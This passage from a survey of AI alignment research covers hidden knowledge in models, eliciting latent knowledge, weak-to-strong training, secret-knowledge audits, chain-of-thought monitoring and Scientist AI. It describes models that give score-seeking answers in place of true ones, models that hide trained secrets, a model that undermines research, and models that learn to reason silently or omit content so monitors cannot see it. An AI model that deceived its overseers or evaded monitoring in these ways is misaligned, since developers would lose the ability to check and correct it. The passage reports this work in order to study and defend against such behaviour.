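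Christiano then looked for a way to make the honest translation "pay for itself". His proposed model has two outputs, one honest and one that predicts human answers. Write N for the trillion bits. Training first settles half of the picture of the world and both outputs, which costs N/2 + 11,000 bits. It then settles the rest, including how people answer questions, but considers only versions in which the two outputs agree on the training questions. If one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the possible versions meets this condition, it takes 10,000 fewer bits than usual to pick one out. The total is

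(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000,

which is the same as for a model that only predicts human answers.

At best this makes the two equally easy to learn. To favour honesty, developers would also need some training questions that people usually get wrong but that a more careful process has answered correctly. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano wrote that he didn't think the attempt had succeeded. He was still fairly optimistic that some approach could handle both trainers' mistakes and how easily an AI can reuse what it knows about people, but he saw many other reasons why the training might fail.

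### Does honesty carry over?

The problem might disappear as models improve. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes an AI that makes money for its user. It buys a company's shares because it has inferred from talks among executives over the past month that a merger is coming. The user has trained it to answer questions that people can reliably answer, and hopes it will also mention the merger and the talks. This will work if "answer honestly" is a natural rule for a model to learn. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists expect smart enough models to learn it. Many alignment researchers are very sceptical.

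*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes a way to test this. Researchers start with a model that has learned English and French from ordinary text, and train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They supply correct answers about grammar and the meanings of words, but none about tone. The model has learned something about tone, because it uses tone to predict which words come next. Bilingual speakers then check its answers about whether a writer sounds angry or sad. If those answers are poor, the model has failed to report what it has learned.

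Researchers could also train the model to give plausible answers about tone, even without knowing which answers are correct. For example, "The writer seems more sad than angry" is the right kind of answer, while a dictionary definition is not. After this training, the model would either tell the truth or make things up convincingly. Christiano hoped that telling the truth would be easier to learn, since the model already has to do it for grammar and vocabulary. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 per cent.

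A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* expected training for plausibility to make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, which could hide the problem without fixing it. A positive result could also be misleading, because pretraining data includes plenty of honest explanations of French but none of things that no human knows. Christiano thought it would be fairer to test a model that plays a game like StarCraft and has to explain what is going on without having read anything about the game.

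He did not expect score-seeking to be a problem in systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Some evidence suggests that more recent models don't have it in its most coherent form either. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* argues that models behave in ways that look dishonest but seem to lack the consistent motive a dishonest person would have.

This is only mildly reassuring, because developers could fail to extract most of a score-seeking model's knowledge even if it had no hidden plan or aim to harm them. Its only goal might be to give answers that score well, whereas a deceptively aligned model gives good answers so that it can gain influence later.

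### When inaccessible information becomes dangerous

If developers can't get at some of a model's knowledge, they lose whatever good they could have done with it. Christiano argues that it also becomes a safety problem when three conditions hold together:

- people care about inaccessible facts;
- agents that can't use inaccessible facts lose out to agents that can;
- some AI systems can use inaccessible facts to gain influence for goals that conflict with human flourishing.

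His reasoning builds on the strategy-stealing assumption. Even if people have a strategy that would serve them as well as an AI's strategy serves the AI, they have to recognise it before they can follow it. They would be at a disadvantage if a model could identify which plans lead to more paperclips but nobody could get it to identify which plans lead to human flourishing.

If people wanted only to live as long as possible, and life expectancy were accessible, they could ask an AI for the actions that would maximise it. But people also want things to be good and not just look good, and footage of smiling faces can't show whether they are. They care about what happens in other people's minds and in distant places. They also want to reach correct moral conclusions, and they could believe they had done so when they hadn't.

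One commenter thought the example of Alice might be misleading because there may be no single fact about what she is "really" thinking. In that case, there is no hidden truth to extract, and people need an answer that is relevant and useful. This is a fair point about thoughts and feelings, but it applies much less to a compromised computer, where there is usually a definite fact that somebody may be trying to hide.

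### The company run on A/B tests

Christiano suggests why hidden facts would matter in competition by imagining a company run entirely on A/B tests. In such a test, a company shows two versions of a product to different customers and keeps the one that does better on an easily checked measure such as sales. This company would use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain and its customers' goodwill would run out. It would make no progress in research, lose the ability to hire, and get into trouble with regulators.

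Suppose each change that passes a company's test raises sales by 1 per cent but makes the code slightly messier, so that engineers work 3 per cent more slowly. After 50 such changes, sales are up by 64 per cent and the engineers work at 22 per cent of their original speed, even though all 50 test results were correct. A rival that could see the damage to the code might reject most of the changes, sell less for a while, and then overtake the company.

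People who could ask their AI systems only about accessible facts would be in a similar position. Even a bank balance is hard to check fully. The owner can read the statement, but also needs to know who controls the account and what would happen if they tried to spend the money. People might also make deals with visible gains and hidden costs, such as leaking critical information or alienating an important ally, and competitors could deliberately offer them such deals. Christiano expects hidden facts to matter even more in biology, cybersecurity and finance than in ordinary business.

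The company could measure more things, such as how long engineers take to make a standard change, and count that in every test. Real managers also use their judgement about things they can't measure. One commenter hoped to build on such judgement by training AI systems to approximate what a person would say after thinking for a very long time. This would work only if human reasoning stays reliable when it continues for much longer than usual. If AI reasoning is reliable in the same way, the main danger is an AI that applies it to the wrong goal.

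Another suggestion was to measure a person's resources in general by how well they could achieve many different goals on average. This is easier than working out what the person ultimately values, but nobody can observe that average directly, because it depends on goals the person won't pursue. The measure would also leave out some important things, such as whether people can still think clearly and without interference.

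Christiano acknowledges that reasonably good measures might exist, or that people might be able to justify most interesting conclusions by explicit reasoning. He is sceptical that these will be enough in the long run, but unsure how bad the problem will be or how soon it will arise. The imaginary company has no access at all to what it can't test, so the example doesn't show how much people would lose with partial access.

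### One goal or any goal

An AI can plan with facts that its developers can't check if its goal gives it a use for them. Developers can't train a model on its total reward over the next 50 years, but a model trained on its reward over the next 50 minutes might generalise to the longer period. If it doesn't, it may still be able to predict and plan for some other quantity that happens to fit how it represents the world.

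This creates an asymmetry that Christiano considers the main thing working against people. People can optimise for human flourishing only if that particular quantity is accessible, while "danger just requires anything to be accessible", provided it is a long-term goal that benefits from gaining influence. Suppose human flourishing and 300 other such goals each have an independent 1 per cent chance of being accessible. The chance that at least one of the 300 others is accessible is then 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

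The assumption of independence matters a lot here, because if models' predictions become useless beyond a few months, all long-term goals may be inaccessible together. An AI could then plan for paperclips in 50 years no better than for human flourishing. This is a real possibility, given Christiano's own doubts about long-term transfer. He thinks the best reason to expect models not to plan intelligently over long periods is that they lack the ability and knowledge. Once they have both, he thinks they will probably use them in unfamiliar situations, even if nobody can predict what for.

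Even if a dangerous goal is accessible, some AI still has to pursue it. Christiano leaves open whether anyone would build such an AI, on purpose or by accident. A later review of his post suggested this could happen if part of an AI system developed aims of its own, since that part could use everything the system knows, including what the developers had never managed to get out of it.

### Could honesty be the easier option?

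The score-seeking policy seems to do unnecessary work. It first computes what is true and then what to say, while an honest policy could stop after the first step. Training that favoured policies that use less computation might therefore favour honesty. But Christiano thinks developers can't simply replace a preference for simple models with a preference for ones that use little computation, because their systems would become less competitive.

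The saving may also be smaller than it looks. As one commenter pointed out, an honest model still has to choose which true statements to make, how precise to be and what to explain. To choose helpfully, it has to consider what the questioner wants to know, which is much of the same work.

Developers might instead make score-seeking harder by hiding facts about people and the training process from the model. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* explains why Christiano considers this a weak defence. Some information will leak, because almost anything people make gives some evidence of how they think. Even if none leaked, the training answers themselves might teach a model how people see the world. The defence would also depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from a model that keeps getting better at inferring them. Christiano would rather include other AI systems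 in the training process, so that the process becomes harder to predict as AI improves.

Another idea is to question two models that can't communicate and reward them for giving the same account, in the hope that the truth is the easiest thing for them to agree on. Christiano doubts this would work by itself. He is somewhat more hopeful about using each model to check the behaviour of its slightly more capable successor, especially if people can also partly understand the successor's internal workings.

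### Designing systems instead of searching for them

Flint takes Christiano's argument as a strong case against building AI by searching for a model that scores well. He compares that search to a chopstick factory where one department makes chopsticks of many shapes and another only sends back scores. Engineers designed aeroplanes and microwaves by working out how the parts should function, and Flint wants more AI research to do the same. If people designed a system to be honest in this way, they would not have to infer its honesty from its answers.

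Christiano agreed that the success of design in other fields was a reason for hope, but said that search was badly outperforming design in AI. He thought AI systems might eventually do the designing, which could narrow the gap. In the meantime, he preferred to prepare for the case where developers keep relying on search.

Designing an AI system by hand might not remove the problem. Even if people understand every part of a new system, whatever it learns from reading a book becomes a part that nobody designed. A researcher who works on hand-written learning algorithms commented that inaccessible information remains very hard to deal with even with such algorithms.

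Christiano preferred iterated amplification, in which people and AI systems work together on hard questions, developers train a new model on the results, and the cycle repeats. He argues in *Inaccessible Information* that this would probably not be enough alone, because models would eventually use some knowledge that the process never produces. The later reviewer was more pessimistic, and expected that any method of getting at inaccessible knowledge would either make systems less effective or create new ways for them to fail.

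Some people may not want to unlock all of a model's capabilities. One commenter would like a model that can predict when the commenter will need medical supplies, as long as nobody can ask it what they are thinking.

Christiano called his argument "pretty informal" and thought there was a reasonable chance that one of its many gaps could allow a solution. He wrote it partly to find those gaps, since he likes to approach a problem by writing out a proof that it has no solution and then looking for the fatal flaw.

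## Could developers learn everything their AI knows?

Inaccessible information would do little harm if a model's overseer always knew at least as much as the model. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) proposes a definition of such an overseer, calling it universal if it is better informed than any computation up to a certain complexity. The overseer could be a large team of people with AI assistants, or a debate between two AIs that a person judges.

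Christiano illustrates why this would help with a model that designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the model has good reason to think the backdoor will work, a universal overseer has the same reason and can reject the design. A universal overseer of the security model would likewise know about the four flaws that the model withholds.

### Comparing two forecasters

To compare an overseer with a model, Christiano needs to say what each of them believes. He asks the overseer and takes the answers at face value. The model might not answer honestly, so he considers every reasonable way of inferring beliefs from its behaviour. For example, someone watching a chess program can assume that it is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it considers strong. The overseer has to do at least as well as the beliefs inferred in any of these ways.

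It would be too much to ask that the overseer be more accurate on every question, because even a poorly informed forecaster is sometimes lucky. Christiano therefore brings in a judge, whose expectations he writes as 𝔼. The overseer's expectations are 𝔼¹ and the model's are 𝔼². The overseer dominates the model, from the judge's point of view, if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. X could be 1 if there is an intruder in the company's network and 0 if there isn't, in which case its expected value is the probability of an intruder. Φ is a piece of information about what the overseer and the model believe, and "nice" means roughly that it is simple to define and concerns only finitely many of their estimates. The left side is the judge's own estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the judge then expects the overseer's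 estimate to be. If the two are always equal, the judge can adopt the overseer's estimate, and hearing what the model believes never gives a reason to change it.

Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of an intruder. Two clues, a server log and a record of network traffic, each point to the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The model has read only the log. The table compares an overseer who has read only the traffic record with one who has read both.

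| Which clues suggest an intruder | Model (log only) | Overseer (traffic only) | Overseer (both clues) | Judge, after hearing the model and either overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Traffic only | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Log only | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 6% | 6% |

The overseer who has read only the traffic record does not dominate the model. If that overseer's estimate is 80 per cent and the model's is 20 per cent, the judge has two equally good clues that disagree and settles on 50 per cent. The model's estimate has given the judge information the overseer lacked. The overseer who has read both clues does dominate the model, because the judge's estimate always matches that overseer's.

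If there is no intruder, the model's 20 per cent in the second row will turn out closer to the truth than the better-informed overseer's 50 per cent. The definition allows for this, since nobody in the judge's position had reason to prefer the model's estimate beforehand.

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, because some computations are far more sophisticated. Christiano lets the overseer grow with the computation it oversees, and hopes it would need only slightly more computing power than that computation. A practical overseer might also inspect the model directly. In one version, two AIs debate in front of a person and can access the model's parameters and internal activity throughout its training.

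### Why universality is hard to achieve

Christiano has no exact rule for which readings of a model's beliefs are reasonable, but his guide is that the reading must not supply the hard computation itself. For example, a program that always prints "yes" doesn't believe a difficult theorem just because "yes" correctly answers whether the theorem is true. A commenter objected that nobody can infer an imperfect reasoner's beliefs from its outputs without first making assumptions about how it goes wrong. Christiano replied that he doesn't need to find the one true reading, because the overseer has to match all the reasonable ones. A belief that someone assigns arbitrarily is easy to match, since no real computation by the model supports it.

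The definition also depends on who is judging. The overseer has to know every fact the judge knows, so a judge who has just thought of a random number would rule out nearly any overseer. Christiano regards this as a defect and expects a better definition would have to say when a belief is justified, which philosophers have long found difficult.

Meeting the definition may be harder than fixing it. Suppose a model predicts what will happen in a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, by simulating every atom in it. The simulation contains a lot of information about Alice and Bob, but only as the positions of atoms. To learn that information, the overseer has to find what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which links arrangements of atoms to facts about people. He hopes this is not much harder than finding the simulation, since a simulation that explains how people behave must already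 contain part of the link.

He is fairly optimistic about AI systems that have reasons for how they design other AI systems, because an overseer who understands the designer's beliefs can also understand why the design should work. He worries much more about methods that "just work". He doubts that any of the practical overseers he proposes would be universal without further ideas.

Universality would also leave out some dangers, because it covers only what a model knows. If a model would turn against its developers after some event it has never considered, it has no hidden belief about this for the overseer to find.

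### A diamond in a vault

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, took up the narrower question of how to train a model to report what it already knows. ARC called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond.

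An AI operates the building's doors, traps and other devices. It relies mainly on a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Most action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the search could find one that lets a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or one that tampers with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect.

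The predictor must have represented the tampering in some form, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. People understand what it means for the diamond to still be in the room, so they only need a truthful answer from the predictor, which already has the information.

More cameras would help for a while, but the AI would then search for plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the AI found ways around them.

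The first method they consider adds a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions. Trainers collect examples in which a weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is obvious and people can answer correctly. They train the reporter on these examples and hope it will also answer truthfully when a strong AI does something nobody can understand.

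To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities describing each dependence. The two nets can have different variables. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

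One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points and gives the matching human answer. Another, the human simulator, ignores almost everything the predictor has computed and reports what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. In the vault example, the human simulator corresponds to the score-seeking policy from the previous section.

If a thief leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is there. As with questions about Alice, the two get the same training scores if people labelled every example correctly, and the simulator scores higher if people made mistakes.

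### Why no solution survived

ARC looked for a training method by playing a game with two roles. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker tries to describe a situation in which the method would produce the wrong reporter. The situation can be unlikely, as long as it is consistent and physically possible, because ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but they think a method that works on messy networks should also work on a tidy one. If anything, they expect the messiness to make honest reporting harder.

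They first tried to improve the training data. People could use AI assistants to investigate the vault and label cases that would have fooled them before. The examples would then rule out a reporter that simulates an unassisted person, but not one that simulates a person with assistants. That reporter would still give wrong answers when the tampering is too subtle for the assistants to detect. Each improvement to the data moves the point at which the simulator starts to mislead people, but the AI can still search beyond that point.

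The researchers also tried to make training prefer the translator when the scores are tied, but the simulator may be simpler and need no more computation. The breaker found a counterexample to every method in the report. The remaining problem, which the researchers call ontology identification, is to find how an AI's way of describing the world corresponds to a human one when the two are very different.

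A method that loses this game might still work on a real model, because training might happen to find the translator. Christiano and colleagues thought that even simple methods were worth trying in practice. In December 2021 they also expected to make significant theoretical progress towards a solution by the end of 2022, or at least to have a clear sense of why the problem was hard. No worst-case solution appeared, and ARC moved on to a more basic question about how neural networks work.

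### From asking a model to explaining it

Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes ARC's plan to find mechanistic explanations of why a network behaves as it does in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train it to avoid any bad behaviour predicted. The plan doesn't depend on the model's answers. An explanation might reveal that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. It could also distinguish the vault's translator from its simulator, since the two compute the same training answers in different ways.

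The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising regularity they have found. Nobody can yet explain what large AI models do in this way. Christiano says he can run GPT-5.6 to measure how often it solves simple mathematics problems, but cannot predict the figure by analysing how the model works.

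The second bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Gradient descent finds behaviours far more complex than a person could design, so perhaps a similar search could find explanations for them. Christiano puts the chance of this below 50%.

ARC tests its methods by comparing them with sampling, which means running a network on many random inputs and averaging the results. For example, a unit might receive a random number from the standard bell curve and output it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Its average output can be calculated as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Running the unit on 10,000 random inputs gives an estimate that is typically off by about 0.006, and one more decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many runs.

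The calculation is easy for one unit and extremely hard for a large network. ARC has built much of its recent work around an idea it calls the Matching Sampling Principle, and reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on one family of problems. It has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for networks with random parameters. These networks are untrained, so the work is a long way from explaining a model like GPT-5.6.

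Success would matter most for rare behaviour. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including such an input. A good enough explanation of the model might reveal the behaviour before it happened. But an explanation of why the model does well in training could leave out mechanisms that contribute nothing to its training score, which might include a plan to wait for a better opportunity.

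Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can do the work of ARC's researchers. He considers ARC's approach a backup for the 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods stop working before AI is broadly superhuman. If the approach won't work, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

### Weak teachers and strong students

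ARC rejected any method with a conceivable counterexample. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) instead studied what ordinary training does when the teacher knows less than the student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they used a small model to stand in for people and a much larger one to stand in for a superhuman AI.

They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. Then they fine-tuned the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers, to estimate the best it could do. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

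PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student it trains scores 70 per cent, and the student trained on correct answers scores 80 per cent. The PGR is then 10/20, or 50 per cent. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

The students nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better depended heavily on the task.

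| Task | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
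| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra fine-tuning without labels, which still left most of the gap |

The confidence method, which gave the most striking result, adds a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. But it made results slightly worse for smaller students, and no method worked well on all three tasks. Results were worst on predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how developers train chatbots to behave well.

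The experiments showed clear signs of the human simulator, or at least of something similar but simpler. When the student was much larger than the teacher, it often improved at first, then got worse as it began to copy the teacher's errors, all within its first pass through the training data. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points. But choosing that moment required correct answers, which developers would not have for a superhuman model. Larger students did copy fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, which is some evidence against the human simulator.

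Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make the problem look too easy. A future model will probably understand people very well, so it may imitate human mistakes much more easily than a large model imitates a small model's quirks. The student models' training data also included text by people who could do these tasks well. Christiano saw the same weakness in testing honesty on French.

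*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes a method for fine-tuning a model without a teacher. The method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. It matched training on correct labels at judging mathematics solutions, judging whether answers are true, and predicting which answers people prefer. It works only for ideas that already come naturally to the model. That could be a problem in the vault example, where "what is true" and "what a person would believe" may both produce consistent labels.

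All these students were at least willing, unlike the model that kept undermining research in the experiments of Terekhov and colleagues.

### Planting a secret

A more direct test is to train a model to hide a fact, rather than a skill as in a password-locked model, and see whether anyone can get it out. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of knowledge in their replies but deny having it when asked. One model, for instance, answered as if the user were a woman but would not say that it thought so. An AI auditor then used various techniques to try to guess each secret.

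One of the simplest and most effective techniques was to write the beginning of a model's reply and let the model continue it, which often led it to reveal what it would otherwise have denied. Techniques that read models' internal activity also helped, especially with a model that gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it.

These results show that auditors can sometimes uncover what a model knows even when it denies knowing it. However, the secrets were small and easy to put into words, while a real model might know things for which people have no words. The researchers also knew the answers, so they could tell when a technique had worked. An auditor of a real model would have to recognise a true answer among plausible false ones. The models' training also taught them to let the secret affect what they wrote, so there was always some trace to find. A model that found an intruder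 and carried on with its work as usual might leave no such trace.

### Reading a model's working

Developers have so far had a much easier way to learn some of what their models are thinking. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a unique opportunity for safety, because people or other AIs can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that it might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

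By the end of 2026 their concern looked justified. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write things down to solve hard problems. The institute gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take the same student about 6 minutes.

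Models have also had trouble controlling what their reasoning contains. This still seemed reassuring in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found little such control in any leading model. By December, newer models were better at leaving out whatever the institute's researchers told them to omit, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

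The causes will be hard to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how a model's development affects its ability to reason without writing and its control over what it writes. Models get better at reasoning without writing as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A model that gives each fragment that actually comes next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to 1/4 lowers the perplexity to 4. The purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so developers who make a better model in the usual way also make one that needs to write less. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

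draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly linked, and asked all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. OpenAI's researchers caution that the two abilities they measured are imperfect guides to how easy a model is to monitor. A model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down. Even so, they expect models to become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.

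Losing the written reasoning may not matter much for a mathematics problem, because developers can check the answer however the model reached it. Written reasoning is more valuable for revealing things nobody thought to ask about. If the security model detects signs of an intruder while repairing a program, those signs might appear in its written reasoning. Developers may never learn about them if the model can do the repair without writing any reasoning down.

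Developers may be able to resist the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Empty or irrelevant reasoning would score zero. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If a reader of its reasoning can predict either answer with 90 per cent confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has provided about 0.53 bits.

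The researchers tried this on three models. Earlier training had made the models' reasoning less useful, for example by compressing it or by teaching the model to evade a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. The method also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose reasoning hadn't been damaged. It needs neither correct answers nor a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach a model to fool a monitor. But it rewards reasoning only for what it reveals about the model's output. A model could score well by stating its answer early and saying little about why, and it would gain nothing by mentioning an intruder that didn't affect its reply.

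## Can developers get useful discoveries from an AI that could not use them itself?

Even if developers could read everything their model knew, the model could still act on that knowledge. A system that can design a vaccine may also be able to design a virus. Some researchers have therefore looked for systems that resemble the chess engine, with a large aligned capability in fields such as medicine and almost no own-use capability.

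One approach is to keep dangerous subjects out of a system's training, or to remove its knowledge of them afterwards. Other proposals would let the system learn about anything but take away its goals or its means of acting.

### Systems that only answer questions

Researchers have long discussed AI "oracles", which only answer questions. Restricting a system to answers limits what it can do directly, but its answers still affect the people who read them. The score-seeking policy in Christiano's argument only answers questions, yet it chooses each answer for its effect on the questioner. An oracle that chose its answers this way to serve some larger goal could act on the world through its readers.

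In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would try to explain the world without trying to change it, and would have no reason to use its discoveries for goals of its own. They break agency into three properties: intelligence, affordances (the available ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of it.

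Even a chess program has a goal by their definition, because it prefers winning to losing. It is harmless because it knows only chess and can only move pieces. A Scientist AI would know far more but have no preferences about what happens, so the good record of chess programs is little evidence of whether a Scientist AI would be safe.

The system would have two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain the available data, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. An inference machine would take a question X and a possible answer Y, and calculate how likely the answer is by averaging over the theories:

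P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data),

where the sum runs over every theory T.

Suppose two theories could explain why a drug helped some patients. Given the data, theory A has a probability of 60 per cent and theory B 40 per cent. A new version of the drug has a 90 per cent chance of working if A is true and 20 per cent if B is. Its overall chance of working is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62 per cent. A system that calculates correctly can't report 75 per cent to get the drug approved, because the theories and data allow only one answer.

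Researchers could use the same probabilities to choose experiments. Testing the new drug would raise the probability of theory A to 87 per cent if the drug worked and lower it to 16 per cent if it failed. An experiment would not change the probabilities if both theories predicted the same result. Bengio and colleagues argue that calculations like these would let AI speed up science without agents that pursue goals.

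The Scientist AI design also addresses the problem that a model trained on human text learns what people say, which may not be true. A Scientist AI would treat the fact that somebody wrote a sentence as an observation, and the sentence being true as one possible reason they wrote it. Forecasts can also influence events, as when a published prediction about an election changes how people vote. To stop the system from gaining influence this way, users could ask it what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist.

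Exact calculation would be far too slow, so a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect the estimates to approach the correct answers as computing power grows. They contrast this with systems trained to maximise a reward, which may use extra computing power to find unintended ways to earn it. But any real network would make errors and might miss a good theory. The researchers compare the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter.

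### Adding the missing goal

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. The user would write a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, takes that action, and includes the results in the next question. The program would supply the goal and the means of acting, and the Scientist AI would supply the intelligence. A user could also ask it how to make a biological weapon.

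A Scientist AI might have no capabilities it could use for its own goals, but anyone who added a goal could use what it knows. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy should estimate the risk of each question and answer, and block those above a limit. If the limit were a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, and the copy estimated the chance at 0.8 per cent with a range of 0.3 to 2 per cent, a cautious rule would block the answer because the top of the range is above the limit. The copy would have to be at least as capable as the system it checked. The researchers also say that technical measures would not be enough without laws and international agreements.

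They describe a research plan, so they can't yet show that a system could know so much without acquiring goals. They think this is possible if training has a single correct solution and the system keeps no memory between questions. The risk of accidental agency would then depend on how closely a real network matched that solution.

### Learning from a model's insides

Chris Olah, a leading researcher on how neural networks work internally, has suggested using a model as a kind of microscope. Developers would train it to make predictions, study its internals to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves. The model would never need to act, and its answers could not mislead anyone because nobody would rely on them. But developers would need to understand its internals much better than anyone understands those of today's large models.

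The closest thing to a test of this idea comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became far better than any human at chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reported finding many human chess concepts in the program's internal activity, although it was trained without any human games. If the program had rediscovered human ideas, it might also have found some that were new to people.

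In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero chooses a move by using a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with others it had searched and rejected.

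At every step of a continuation, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, z. The researchers represented a concept as another list, v, and measured how strongly the concept was present by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, written v·z. They searched for a v that gave the preferred continuation a higher score than the rejected ones at every step. (For some concepts they reversed this, because a good plan may work by avoiding something.)

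Suppose a layer produces (2, 5, 1) in the preferred continuation and (2, 1, 4) in a rejected one. The list v = (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 1, so the preferred continuation scores higher. Many other lists would also score it higher, but each further comparison rules some out. The researchers looked for the remaining list whose entries had the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. This tends to make most entries zero, which helps to isolate a single idea.

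Most of the concepts the researchers found this way were not useful. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce each remaining concept better than patterns from human games could, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of those that had passed the first test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

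### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final stage. Each first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

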